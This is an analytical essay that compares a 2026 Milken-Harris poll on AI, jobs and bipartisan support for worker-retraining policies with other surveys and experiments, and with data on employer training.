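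The questions about AI itself are better evidence of fear. Forty-six percent of workers felt that they were training the AI systems that could replace them, and among Gen Z workers the figure was 56 percent. In one nearly literal case described in the newsletter, Meta was recording employees' keystrokes, mouse movements and screenshots to train its AI models, with no way to opt out, in the same week that it announced about 8,000 layoffs. Most of the 46 percent probably had something less direct in mind, such as correcting a chatbot's drafts or documenting how they do their work. If about 200 of the workers polled belong to Gen Z, the 56 percent figure has a margin of error of at least 7 points, so the true share may not be a majority.

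Sixty-four percent of workers also thought that if they lost a job to AI, they would be on their own, with no meaningful support from their employer, the government or anyone else. Sixty-six percent of leaders agreed, which is perhaps more revealing, since employers are one possible source of that support. It is unclear whether the leaders were thinking of their own staff or of American workers in general.

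Leaders' forecasts give workers some reason to worry. Fifty-six percent expected entry-level roles to be the first that companies cut, and 25 percent expected roughly half of current workforce roles to be gone by 2031. Harris's researchers write that executives "plan to eliminate" the entry-level jobs first, but their figure measures what leaders expect. A leader can expect cuts across the economy without planning any. IBM, for example, was tripling its entry-level hiring, according to the same newsletter. Most leaders did not predict that half of all roles would disappear, and the end of a role does not always mean the loss of a job. A company can move the person to other work, as IKEA did when it retrained customer service staff as interior design advisors.

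These forecasts are also hard to reconcile with the answers on AI-washing. If most companies are less advanced than they claim, AI may be further from replacing their workers than their announcements suggest. Schwartz raised this on the panel, asking whether people might conclude that their jobs were safe. Harris and Milken use both findings to argue for urgency, but the answers on AI-washing are evidence that change inside companies is slower than it looks. AI-washing could still hurt workers if executives cut jobs based on their own publicity.

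### Whether the gap is widening

A pollster needs at least two measurements of a gap to say that it is widening, but the press release gives only the 2026 figures. The Harris Poll writes on its page about the series that "this time" the project turned to the AI workforce transition, which suggests that the subject was new.

Earlier editions don't appear to contain a baseline. In the 2024 slides, leaders named AI and cybersecurity as the most disruptive issues in their industry, and job loss was among their main concerns about AI. But no slide title mentions workforce readiness, support for the six policies or what companies were doing for their workers. An older edition, which Business Wire carried, dealt with supply chains, outsourcing and a volatile economy.

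Since 2024 was the project's fifth year and 2026 its seventh, there should have been a sixth edition in 2025. Milken Institute's *Event Recap Report* (2025), a 14-page account of that year's conference, doesn't mention one. This is only weak evidence that there wasn't one, because a recap can leave things out. But if Harris had an earlier figure for the say-do gap, the press release would probably have included it. The gap may well have grown as companies bought more AI, but without an earlier figure, calling it "widening" is a guess.

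Harris could test this by asking the same questions again. With about 500 leaders in each poll, chance would be an unlikely explanation only if the share who say their company takes part in a policy changed by more than about 6 points, for example from 45 percent to below 39.

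## Whether other polls find the same agreement

Several pollsters asked Americans about AI and work in 2026, some using random samples. None of the polls below included the Milken-Harris question about keeping workforce readiness out of partisan politics, so this section compares answers to related questions.

### Protecting workers as a goal

The nearest equivalent is a poll by AP-NORC (2026), which interviewed 2,140 adults from its probability panel on September 24–28, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. It asked how important several aims should be in the US government's approach to AI. About eight in ten adults rated protecting workers "extremely" or "very" important, and about as many said the same of keeping AI under human control. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans gave these answers, but its summary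 has no separate figure for each party. With 669 Republicans and 1,066 Democrats in the sample, a difference of up to about 5 points between the parties could be due to chance.

This is very close to the 83 percent in the Milken-Harris poll, and it is better evidence. Respondents rated importance on a scale, which invites less automatic agreement than a statement does. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press story on the poll, reports that only about half rated promoting innovation as highly, and slightly fewer rated competing with China that way. Respondents who were agreeing with everything would not have produced a 30-point difference between two aims.

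However, protecting workers is also a goal that nearly everyone shares, and people who share it could still disagree about whether to retrain workers, restrict layoffs or slow AI down. In the same poll, 76 percent of Democrats but 54 percent of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. Republicans were also more likely to give high priority to economic growth and competition with other countries, and Democrats to limiting environmental harm. A costly program for workers might have to compete with these aims.

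In a YouGov (2026) poll for *The Economist* on May 9–11, 77 percent of Democrats and 68 percent of Republicans thought AI was moving too fast, a smaller gap than in the September poll. The two pollsters recruit people differently, so the lower Republican figure in September may not mean that Republicans changed their minds.

### Worry about jobs

The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed its probability panel twice, from February 17 to March 20 and from June 16 to July 19. In the summer wave, it asked 1,320 adults what effect AI would have on employment and jobs over the next ten years. Fifty-eight percent expected a negative effect and 12 percent a positive one. Sixty-six percent of Democrats and 50 percent of Republicans expected a negative effect.

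In two other polls, most adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. Live interviewers for Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) called random telephone numbers on March 19–23 and reached 1,397 adults. Seventy percent expected AI to reduce job opportunities, up from 56 percent in April 2025. CBS News (2026) used YouGov's opt-in panel to ask 2,064 adults on May 13–15 whether AI would increase, decrease or not affect the number of jobs available in the US, and 65 percent said AI would decrease it.

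The three pollsters recruited respondents in different ways but found similar gaps between Democrats and Republicans, of 16, 17 and 18 points. If people who volunteer for online panels had very unusual views about AI and work, the CBS results should look different from the other two. The similarity is mildly reassuring about the Milken-Harris poll, which probably used volunteers too.

Fewer people fear for their own jobs. Only 30 percent of employed adults in the Quinnipiac poll were concerned that AI might make their job obsolete, with little difference between Republicans (26 percent) and Democrats (24 percent). The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) gives a higher figure for the employed, 41 percent, with Democrats at 50 percent and Republicans at 32. Its spring wave asked about losing a job or having hours reduced, and the total may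 be higher because a cut in hours is easier to imagine than an obsolete job. The polls may differ on the party gap partly by chance, since Quinnipiac had only 800 employed respondents to divide among three groups.

Most people expect AI to take jobs, but mainly other people's. This fits the Milken-Harris poll, in which more workers supported wage insurance than expected to use it. These answers don't show how much people would pay for a program they think someone else will need.

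The party gap nearly disappears when people are asked about their concerns instead of their predictions. Narrative Strategies, a public affairs firm, asked 1,033 registered voters to tick everything that concerned them about AI. Fifty percent of Democrats and 47 percent of Republicans ticked job losses or changes in how people make a living. Overall, 48 percent ticked jobs, about as many as ticked privacy but fewer than the 59 percent who ticked misinformation and scams. The poll therefore doesn't support Kornbluh and Rodney's claim that jobs matter most.

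### Whether the government does enough

Annenberg asked in both waves whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. The share answering "too little" rose from 65 percent in the spring to 68 percent in the summer, a change small enough to be chance. It rose from 77 to 80 percent among Democrats and from 53 to 58 percent among Republicans. The spring figure for Republicans had a margin of error of about 5.6 points, if the design effect for the whole sample also applies to the 510 Republicans in that wave. It is therefore uncertain whether a majority of Republicans held this view in the spring, but a majority probably did by the summer.

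(Annenberg's figures for independents in the spring disagree: 72 percent in its announcement and 61 percent in its full results. The group in the full results had only 162 people and included those who gave no party, so neither number deserves much weight.)

Quinnipiac asked whether the government was "doing enough to regulate the use of AI, or not". Seventy-four percent said it was not, with a gap of 29 points between the parties.

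| Poll | Answer | All | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, September | Protecting workers is a highly important government aim | About 80% | Similar | Similar |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | AI will have a negative effect on jobs | 58% | 50% | 66% |
| Quinnipiac University, March | AI will reduce job opportunities | 70% | 61% | 78% |
| CBS News, May | AI will decrease the number of jobs | 65% | 56% | 74% |
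| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 68% | 58% | 80% |
| Quinnipiac University, March | Government is not doing enough to regulate AI | 74% | 59% | 88% |
| CBS News, May | Government policy will not make sure AI is used appropriately | 67% | 47% | 80% |

The gap widens down the table, from almost nothing on the goal to 33 points on what the government will achieve. Some of the gap may have little to do with AI. In 2026 "the government" meant a Republican president and Congress, and a Republican who favors stricter rules may not want to criticize them in a poll. The gap could shrink or reverse under a Democratic president. The questions were also about regulating AI in general, which is a different task from retraining people. A respondent who wanted more regulation might have been thinking of fake videos or children's safety.

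In its spring wave, Annenberg also asked who should take the lead on regulation. Fifty-two percent chose the federal government, 15 percent chose the states and 33 percent were unsure. Agreement that the government should do more may therefore be firmer than any view of which government should do it. Among the Milken-Harris leaders, 88 percent agreed with a statement calling for a coordinated national response, whereas Annenberg offered the public an alternative to federal leadership and let people say they weren't sure.

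Another Annenberg question comes closest to testing the Harris Poll researchers' claim that AI readiness may be the country's most bipartisan issue. Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris, the 2024 Democratic candidate, would have done a better or worse job than President Trump in eight policy areas. The gap between the parties was smallest on AI regulation, but it was still 65 points, with 73 percent of Democrats and 8 percent of Republicans saying that Kamala Harris would have done better. On immigration, inflation and the economy, the gap was 75 or 76 points. AI regulation seems less partisan than older issues, perhaps because it is new, but most people in both parties still favored their own side when asked to compare two politicians.

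### Support for particular measures

The surveys with random samples provide much less evidence about the six policies in the Milken-Harris poll, because their questions were about goals and regulation in general. Most polling on particular measures comes from organizations that want those measures.

Working Families Power, a progressive organizing group, surveyed 2,511 working-class registered voters with the Justice Research Fund. According to The New Republic, at least 80 percent wanted government support for retraining people who lose jobs to AI. Similar majorities wanted to require companies to give notice before replacing jobs with AI and to pay a tax toward the programs. The six Milken-Harris policies also include training and notice, but not the tax.

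The group's spokesperson described this as agreement "across politics", but the article doesn't give results by party. It also doesn't give the survey's dates or say how the group recruited respondents. The sample is unusual because the group defined working-class by income, education, type of work, home ownership and savings, and included extra voters from swing districts. In at least one heavily loaded question, the group asked respondents whether they agreed that AI "should work for working people, not just make billionaires richer". Seventy-three percent agreed, a smaller share than supported the measures, so the voters were not agreeing with everything that sounded populist.

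The AFL-CIO, the largest US federation of unions, reported even higher support. It hired David Binder Research to survey 1,164 registered voters in mid-April, including an oversample of 364 union members, according to People's World's *Voters trust unions over corporations to deal with AI*. In *New Polling*, the federation said that more than nine in ten respondents backed most of its proposals, including training requirements. Ninety-five percent wanted a human to make the final decision on anything affecting a worker's employment, and 85 percent wanted workers to have a say in how technology is designed.

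The federation also reports party gaps of only 3 to 6 points on transparency, human oversight and a voice for workers. These gaps may come from a separate survey by Data for Progress, a progressive polling group, rather than the new poll. The School Leader's *Voters Demand AI Guardrails and Trust Labor to Lead* reports 85 percent support in the Data for Progress results for telling workers when AI monitors them, while the Binder poll found 94 percent on a similar question. The nine-point difference between two polls for the same sponsor shows how much results depend on wording and sample. Most of these proposals concern how employers use AI to manage people, and a duty to tell workers that software is monitoring them is different from a duty to warn them that it will replace them.

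The poll's findings on training have the most support from other surveys. HarrisX, which like The Harris Poll belongs to Stagwell, surveyed 1,000 low-wage workers through an online panel from October 28 to November 11, 2025, for Merit America, a nonprofit that provides job training. All earned under $50,000 a year and had a bachelor's degree or less. In HarrisX's *Findings from a Nationwide Survey of Low-Wage Workers* (2025), 86 percent said they would take free training if offered it. That is well above the two-thirds of workers in the Milken-Harris poll who said they would enroll in a government program after losing a job to AI, though the HarrisX question didn't ask workers to imagine losing their job.

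Workers who are willing to train may still be unable to. Sixty percent of these low-wage workers said housing costs had stopped them from pursuing education or training, and 57 percent said the same of groceries. This supports the view that free tuition alone would leave many people out. Seventy-three percent chose job training over higher education as the best route to the American Dream, so a community college program might attract more of them if it looked like job training.

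The same survey supports the view in Kornbluh and Rodney's article that workers want more than a check, since 77 percent said they would keep working even if a guaranteed income let them stop. But 70 percent would stop the development of AI that might eliminate jobs. At least for low-paid workers, that is hard to reconcile with the article's claim that workers do not want to stop the technology.

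The best evidence that support for training crosses party lines comes from the US-Canada study by Beatrice Magistro of Northeastern University and colleagues. They gave 6,000 people randomly chosen scenarios in which either AI or offshoring disrupted the economy, and asked them to evaluate possible responses. Northeastern University reports that people in both countries, regardless of party, ranked retraining first, more regulatory oversight second and larger safety nets third. A ranking is more informative than approval of one policy at a time, because respondents can't rank every policy first.

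Magistro also found differences despite the shared first choice. People who expect AI to complement workers tended to favor retraining and social insurance, and leaned liberal. Those who expect it to replace workers were more inclined to favor immigration restrictions and taxes on companies that automate, and leaned conservative. Magistro added that people disagree about whether retraining means teaching workers to use AI or preparing them for jobs that AI is less likely to affect. A government designing a program would have to choose between those aims or pay for both.

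### Who would carry it out

The public has little confidence in almost anyone who might run such programs. When AP-NORC asked which party people trusted to handle AI better, 23 percent chose the Democrats, 21 percent chose the Republicans, and 39 percent trusted neither. Thirty-one percent approved of how President Trump was handling AI.

Fox News (2026) asked 1,001 registered voters a similar question on April 17–20, and 51 percent chose the Democrats and 46 percent the Republicans. A smaller share picked a party in the AP-NORC poll, probably because it let people choose neither, which suggests that many of the preferences in the Fox poll were weak. Neither party had much of an advantage on AI in either poll.

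Many people also doubt what government policy can achieve. Two-thirds of adults in the CBS poll thought government policy probably or certainly would not ensure that AI is used appropriately, although a slim majority of Republicans thought it would. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that 63 percent of voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. Many people seem to want the government to act on AI but doubt that it will do so well. Someone who holds both views could easily turn against a particular bill.

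Employers also got low ratings. In the AFL-CIO's poll, only 6 percent of voters rated employers positively for dealing with the threat to jobs, compared with 38 percent for unions, 17 percent for the Democratic Party and 10 percent for the Republicans. The AFL-CIO is a union federation, so its poll is not the best source on the popularity of unions, but other surveys also find distrust of business. In Quinnipiac's poll, 76 percent of adults said that businesses were not open enough about their use of AI. In the CBS poll, 78 percent of respondents, including 71 percent of Republicans, thought that AI companies were encouraging the use of AI in order to replace human workers.

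Views of AI companies are becoming more partisan, according to The Harris Poll's own data. Each year the firm surveys Americans for the news outlet Axios about the reputations of 100 well-known companies. On May 19, two weeks after the Milken-Harris release, Axios (2026) reported that OpenAI's score was 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, up from 1 point higher in 2024. The gap had also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X. Anthropic, which had clashed with the Trump administration over military and surveillance uses of its models, had a gap of only 1 point.

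The ratings come from an online survey of 18,523 people in February and March, but each person rated only three companies. According to Axios (2026), each company's score is based on 325 people, so the score within one party may be based on little more than a hundred. Harris also changed its scoring formula in 2026, dropping some attributes and adding others. Harris says this barely moved average scores, but it could still have changed the gap between the parties. However, OpenAI's 11-point shift is large, and similar shifts at several companies make an accident less likely.

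Gerzema told Axios that "the cultural fault lines are quickly being drawn" over AI, but the Milken-Harris release describes a historic consensus. Both could be right, because the parties can agree about helping workers while they increasingly disagree about the companies that make the technology. That disagreement could weaken the consensus, since programs for workers will probably involve those companies as taxpayers, trainers or partners. For example, a Democrat who distrusts OpenAI may object to it running the training, and a Republican who admires it may object to taxing it.

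### What the other polls leave untested

The most general part of the Milken-Harris finding is that large majorities in both parties want the government to look after workers as AI spreads. AP-NORC's result makes this safe to accept, because the evidence no longer depends on a panel that may be unrepresentative or a statement that is easy to agree with. Surveys with different sponsors and methods also show demand for retraining, and Magistro's study finds it in both parties.

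Support for the rest of the six policies is much less certain. The working-class poll found support for advance notice, but gives no figures by party. None of the other polls tested wage insurance, portable benefits, tax incentives for employers or mandatory impact assessments as responses to AI, so among the polls here, only the Milken-Harris poll provides evidence that most workers support them. The evidence that business leaders strongly support the policies also comes only from that poll, because none of the other pollsters questioned senior executives about them.

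## Whether support survives costs, arguments and party cues

People can easily tell a pollster that workers should be prepared for AI, but their support may weaken once a bill in Congress has a cost and opponents, and party leaders tell them which side to take. Some surveys recreate part of that pressure by adding counterarguments or forcing a choice. Several teams of economists and political scientists have also run experiments to see what changes people's minds.

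### Support after hearing the other side

The largest of these surveys, by the Center for Shared AI Prosperity (CSAIP), tested 79 economic policies on 56,000 people. For each policy they judged, respondents read a very short argument in favor and one against, then had to support or oppose the policy. CSAIP reports net support, the percentage in favor minus the percentage against. Because there was no undecided option, a score of +40 means that 70 percent were in favor and 30 percent against.

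Sixty-one of the policies kept more supporters than opponents. Forty-eight scored at least +15, and the top dozen scored at least +40. Measures on the labor market and workforce development did significantly better than the other three groups, which covered taxes, income support, and the ownership and governance of companies. This is a harder test than the Milken-Harris poll because it removes the easy option of answering "don't know" and gives people a reason to say no.

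CSAIP's article is less helpful on the six Milken-Harris policies individually. It reports that Americans strongly support job retraining and compensation for workers affected by automation. Wage insurance was among the 79 policies, but its score, like all the individual scores, is in a separate spreadsheet. The article doesn't mention advance notice or portable benefits.

The totals also suggest that mentioning AI does not make a policy more popular. Of the 48 policies that mentioned AI, 31 had majority support. If CSAIP counted majorities the same way throughout, so did 30 of the 31 policies that did not mention AI. The most likely explanation is that the AI policies included unfamiliar taxes and ownership schemes, while the others were older ideas that people already liked.

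CSAIP favors redistribution, and it chose both the policies and the pollster. It says its one-sentence arguments give only an initial read of how the policies compare. A month of television advertising against a particular bill would be a tougher test of public support. The article gives no results by party.

### A choice between workers and AI companies

Blue Rose Research, CSAIP's polling partner, does break down its results by vote. *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* reports its survey of 6,594 people on March 11, 2026. Respondents chose which of two priorities mattered more for the government. One was to help workers who lose their jobs to AI by funding new jobs and basic benefits, even if that limited tech companies' profits. The other was to give those companies incentives to outcompete the rest of the world, even if they profited while eliminating American jobs.

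| Government's more important priority | All | Harris voters | Swing voters | Trump voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help displaced workers | 58% | 67% | 56% | 50% |
| Incentives for tech companies | 20% | 15% | 23% | 24% |
| Not sure | 22% | 18% | 21% | 26% |

Every group favored workers over the companies, Trump voters by two to one. But the gap between Harris and Trump voters was 17 points, compared with 3 points between Democrats and Republicans on the Milken-Harris statement about partisan politics. Support was also softer, because Trump voters would have split evenly if every undecided one had chosen the companies.

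ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from a think tank that promotes technological innovation, calls the whole Blue Rose report a Democratic messaging document. The last part of the report does measure how well different messages raise support for Democrats. ITIF also objects that the question is worded as if workers can gain only at the expense of tech companies, and leaves out the chance that higher productivity raises living standards for everyone. This criticism is fair. Choosing the second option means accepting job losses for the sake of corporate profits, which few people would want to endorse, so the 38-point lead is probably too large.

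ITIF also complains that Blue Rose primed people with talk of a rigged economy. This is less convincing for the question about workers, because the dates on the slides show that Blue Rose asked about a rigged economy in a different survey, three months earlier. That earlier question also offered the opposite view, that things are mostly fair. ITIF wants governments to do more for workers displaced by technology, so it objects to blaming companies rather than to helping workers.

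Neither option in the table would cost respondents anything directly. Blue Rose did ask who should pay for a program to protect workers from AI-driven job loss, but offered only two answers besides "not sure". Forty-nine percent of respondents, and 50 percent of Trump voters, chose a tax on the companies that profit most from AI. Another 27 percent chose a tax on people with more than $50 million. Almost all respondents could expect someone else to pay either tax. None of these surveys tested whether people would accept higher taxes of their own or cuts to other programs.

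Fifty-four percent of Blue Rose's respondents wanted the government to make sure displaced workers had new jobs, while 17 percent wanted it to give people money directly. This fits Kornbluh and Rodney's claim that workers don't want "a check to sit it out", although some people surely want both a job and a check.

Support for a policy can depend greatly on the alternative offered. In a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 57 percent preferred a ban on local data centers to data centers with no AI-specific rules. When the alternative was data centers with guardrails, including worker retraining, support for the identically worded ban fell to 38 percent. The Milken-Harris poll did not present its policies against alternatives, and any of them might lose support if it did.

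Retraining looks less dominant when people have to choose from a list of ideas for policymakers. Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,000 adults in which 37 percent chose free retraining for all workers. About as many chose taxing AI companies to pay every American a dividend (40 percent) and easier access to unemployment benefits (36 percent). The shares for the whole list add up to about 200 percent, so people could evidently choose more than one idea, and most still left retraining out.

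### What random assignment adds

A poll that finds more support for retraining among people who worry about AI can't show that worry is the reason. Worried people may also be poorer, older or more likely to be Democrats, and any of those differences could explain their answers. As with weighting, pollsters can adjust only for traits they have measured.

In a survey experiment, a computer randomly assigns people to groups. One group might read a speech about AI and jobs, while a control group reads nothing. Because the assignment is random, the groups should be alike on average beforehand, even in traits nobody measured. Everyone then answers the same question. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would explain, the speech caused the difference.

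Random assignment also reduces the problem with opt-in panels. If volunteers' support for government action is five points higher than other people's, both groups' figures will be five points too high, but the difference between them will still be right unless volunteers also react differently to the speech.

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, used this design with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. The control group had 3,304 people. The others read one of three statements by a fictitious politician. The optimistic one promised to promote AI and automation, the pessimistic one to protect workers from them, and the balanced one to do both. In the control group, 64 percent said politicians should intervene on AI and automation. With 2,650 people reading the pessimistic statement,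 the margin of error on a comparison with the control group is

1.96 × √(0.64 × 0.36 / 3,304 + 0.71 × 0.29 / 2,650) ≈ 0.024, or 2.4 points.

The table shows how much each statement changed the answers, in percentage points, after the researchers adjusted for age, occupation and other traits.

| Statement | Want politicians to intervene | Mention job losses as a reason | Willing to sign a petition |
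|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No clear change |

The speeches did change support for intervention, but only slightly. Even after an optimistic speech about AI, about 61 percent would still have wanted politicians to act. That speech lowered demand for action only among people who had started out pessimistic, and the pessimistic speech raised concern about jobs mostly among people who had started out optimistic. Battiston and colleagues found no significant difference in these reactions by political ideology or country.

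A follow-up survey of 2,991 of the same people about two months later found that the effect on policy preferences had disappeared. Longer exposure may not have much more effect. In the field experiment *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), an AI assistant argued one side for eight weeks, mainly on universal basic income, and barely changed opinions.

The petitions give a rare measure of how much people care. Respondents could choose an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced petition, and almost 43 percent of the whole sample said they would sign one. At the end of the survey they got a link to the petition on Change.org. About 3 percent of the sample signed, or only about one in fourteen of those who said they would. The nuisance of visiting another site or distrust of the link may have put some people off, but signing a petition is still far less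 trouble than changing a vote.

### Other attempts to change minds

Most other experiments also found that support for particular policies is hard to change. Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told randomly chosen Americans that experts expected AI to replace workers in a wide range of jobs by 2026, by 2030 or by 2060. According to the abstract of their *Journal of Politics* article, carried in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), reading any of these forecasts somewhat increased concern about technological unemployment among their 2,440 respondents, but did not increase support for funding for retraining, limits on automation or a universal basic income.

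UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that only the 2060 forecast clearly raised worry about losing a job. The researchers suggest that people found the nearer dates hard to believe. Menon and Zhang ran the survey in March 2024, and someone reading about AI that can write software today would compare the claim with experience. The groups were also fairly small, and if each had about 610 people, the experiment could easily have missed a change of up to 5 points in support for a policy.

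Earlier, Magistro, Loewen and colleagues (2024), in *Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss*, tested whether hearing about the benefits of automation changed people's views. About 8,000 people in the United States, Canada, Britain and Australia read about a company introducing labor-saving technology. One group read only about lost jobs and wages, and another read that some jobs would be gained, some would be lost and prices might fall. The remaining group saw four tables in which the numbers for prices, jobs and wages varied at random. This method, called a conjoint experiment, shows how much each number matters when the others stay the same.

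People thought the company's decision was fairer when they knew about the benefits, and price cuts of 20 to 50 percent had the largest effect. But support for the eight policy responses was about the same in every group. Retraining was always the favorite, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to fund it, because its popularity did not depend on people hearing only bad news. The results also suggest that opponents of rules on employers would do best to argue that the rules keep prices high.

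Ladreit (2022), in *Automation and Public Policy Preferences*, explains part of this stability. Ladreit showed 2,977 Americans an article about a food company laying off a fifth of its staff. Some versions said machines would replace the workers, and the control version gave no reason. On average, naming automation as the cause did not raise support for government intervention. The sample was large enough to detect an effect as small as 0.13 standard deviations.

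In the control group, close to 75 percent supported retraining, and about as many supported financial help for people who lost their jobs. So most of the support for retraining workers displaced by AI may be support for retraining anyone laid off. Ladreit also found that the automation article made people more anxious about American jobs in general, but not about their own.

Information about a person's own job might therefore have more effect, but the evidence is mixed. Berkman Klein Center's *No rage against machines* (2019) summarizes three earlier experiments by Zhang that did not increase support for policies that prepare workers for automation, even though at least one told people how likely they were to lose their jobs. But in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, Golin and Rauh gave American workers similar estimates for their occupations, which changed their views on taxes and government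 handouts. Battiston and colleagues cite a more recent experiment in which watching videos of an AI model doing their most frequent core task affected workers' support for AI regulation and a tax on automation, but not for ordinary redistribution. If more workers see AI do their jobs, opinion may shift toward restricting the technology rather than toward the training and insurance that make up much of the Milken-Harris list.

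### Beliefs that already follow party lines

Sophie Borwein and colleagues reached a more worrying conclusion in *Public Opinion Quarterly*, that politicians could easily exploit divisions over AI. The abstract, *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, describes a survey of 6,056 Americans and Canadians about who would win and lose from AI. The researchers used latent class analysis, a statistical method, to group people with similar patterns of answers. They found four groups, according to *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026). People who saw AI as a threat to workers and consumers preferred policies that delay or prevent job losses, while more optimistic people preferred to help workers adapt. These beliefs already lined up with party preferences.

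This is compatible with Battiston and colleagues' finding that political messages reduced polarization, because the two teams measured different things. Borwein's team measured what people already believed and how it related to party. Battiston's team measured how people reacted to one speech, and by "polarization" they meant how often people chose the optimistic or pessimistic petition over the balanced one. Democrats and Republicans can start out with different views and still both move toward the middle after reading the same statement.

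Battiston and colleagues think parties have little to gain from making AI a defining issue, while Borwein and colleagues think politicians could exploit the divisions over it. Neither study settles the disagreement, because neither tested a party cue, meaning a signal of where one's own party stands. Battiston's politician was fictitious, and Borwein's respondents were not reacting to a politician at all. The 2024 experiment gives reason to doubt that one speech could split the public, but it is much weaker evidence about the effect of years of speeches by leaders whom voters already love or hate.

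### What the 83 percent would withstand

Support for the goal behind the 83 percent figure looks firm. Neither counterarguments nor praise for AI turned majorities against helping workers, and retraining kept its support in every experiment designed to change it. But the exact number depends a good deal on the question format. In the AI Policy Institute survey, three agree-disagree statements about keeping AI under control got between 82 and 86 percent agreement, while eight questions about government oversight in other formats got between 59 and 78 percent. The topics differ, but agreement in the low eighties is typical for an appealing statement about AI.

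Cross-party agreement is not unusual either. Voice of the People's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026) lists 106 policies, on 14 topics, that majorities of both Republicans and Democrats supported nationally. Nearly all the questions came from actual legislation or executive branch proposals, but agreement between the parties' voters is not enough to pass a law.

Party cues are the greatest risk to the consensus, but also the risk with the least direct evidence. *Trump and AI* (2026), a September survey of 1,007 likely voters, suggests that naming a politician can divide the parties. Eighty percent of Democrats and 73 percent of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation in AI, but 4 percent of Democrats and 40 percent of Republicans approved of Trump's handling of AI policy. Another 42 percent of Republicans weren't sure, so party cues may still sway many of them.

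The parties' positions on AI could also change. Magistro's research in the US and Canada found that people who expected AI to replace workers leaned conservative. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) reported that in June 2025, 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. By 2026, several polls found Democrats clearly more worried than Republicans. These surveys asked different questions, but the pattern suggests that attitudes to AI are not yet tied to either party and may depend on who is in power.

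*How new issues become polarized* offers a reason for the early agreement. Its survey of legislators and case studies found broad bipartisan support for AI policy when coalitions had not settled and the parties had no established positions. It lists possible triggers for a partisan split, including rival definitions of the problem and disputes over policy tools. Local officials showed an early version of the dispute over tools. In surveys from 2022 and 2023, *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) found that Democrats and Republicans had fairly similar views of AI's effects but differed more over policy.

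If the parties split over the policies on the Milken-Harris list, the most likely division is between those that help workers adapt and those that slow down the changes. Community college, portable benefits and wage insurance help workers adapt. Advance notice and impact assessments are closer to slowing the changes, because they could delay job cuts. A tax on AI companies to pay for any of these policies would give the parties something else to disagree about, although Trump voters in the Blue Rose survey liked the idea about as much as Harris voters did.

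That last result hints that the split may not follow party lines. The Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026) describes two possible alliances in Congress. Progressive Democrats and populist Republicans could join to restrain tech companies and slow AI, or pragmatists in both parties could join to speed up its adoption.

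## What other evidence shows about employers, and why they hold back

The poll's claim about employers is easier to check than its claim about politics, because companies' actions show up in their training programs, securities filings and layoff notices. Other researchers have also surveyed representative samples of workers and large numbers of firms about how they are dealing with AI.

### Training and communication

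In November 2025, 15.9 percent of employed Americans in a nationally representative sample said their employer offered any AI training, according to the New York Fed's *Use of Gen AI in the Workplace* (2026). In the Milken-Harris poll, published about six months later, 22 percent of workers said they had received formal training in the past year. The questions differ, and training probably became more common between the two surveys, but the figures are close enough that Harris is unlikely to have polled a group with unusually little training.

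The New York Fed's survey also partly justifies employers' reluctance to provide training. Only 38 percent of workers said AI training was important to them. The most common reason the others gave was that they didn't expect to use AI in their jobs, and a company has little reason to train people who won't use the tools. But only 15.9 percent of workers were offered training, so at least 22 percent thought it was important and weren't offered it. That is probably a better measure of unmet need than the 41 percent in the Milken-Harris poll who had no AI support. Workers without a college degree were among those who valued training most and had the least access to it.

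Many employers also communicate poorly. In Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which draws on a randomly recruited panel, 49 percent of employees said in August 2026 that their organization had integrated AI, but only 26 percent said it had communicated a clear plan for doing so. So at least 23 percent of employees, nearly half of those whose organizations had integrated AI, had heard no clear plan. Some may have missed a plan that their employer did communicate. Still, the result agrees with the Milken-Harris finding that few workers had a clear account of what AI would mean for their role.

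Each August, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York surveys businesses in New York and northern New Jersey about AI, which helps show whether employers are catching up. The table combines figures from the New York Fed's *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026) with the 2025 retraining figure that Ma (2025) reported for *Fortune* in *You’re much more likely to get retrained than fired due to AI*. The last two rows are calculated from the first two.

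| Service firms in the region | August 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI | 40% | 61% |
| Retrain workers because of AI, as a share of AI users | 35% | Just over a third |
| Use AI and retrain, as a share of all firms | About 14% | About 21% |
| Use AI and don't retrain, as a share of all firms | About 26% | About 40% |

More firms were retraining workers in 2026, but many more were using AI without doing so. This is some evidence for the "widening gap" in the Milken-Harris press release, although it comes from one region and doesn't measure what the firms said in public.

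In the surveys, service firms as a group retrained workers about as much as they had planned. In 2025, nearly half of the service firms using AI, or nearly 20 percent of all service firms, planned to retrain workers within six months, according to Ma. A year later, about 21 percent of all service firms were retraining. The comparison is rough because the surveys don't follow individual firms and some of the 21 percent had only just started using AI. Thirteen percent had expected layoffs, but only 4 percent of AI users reported any in 2026.

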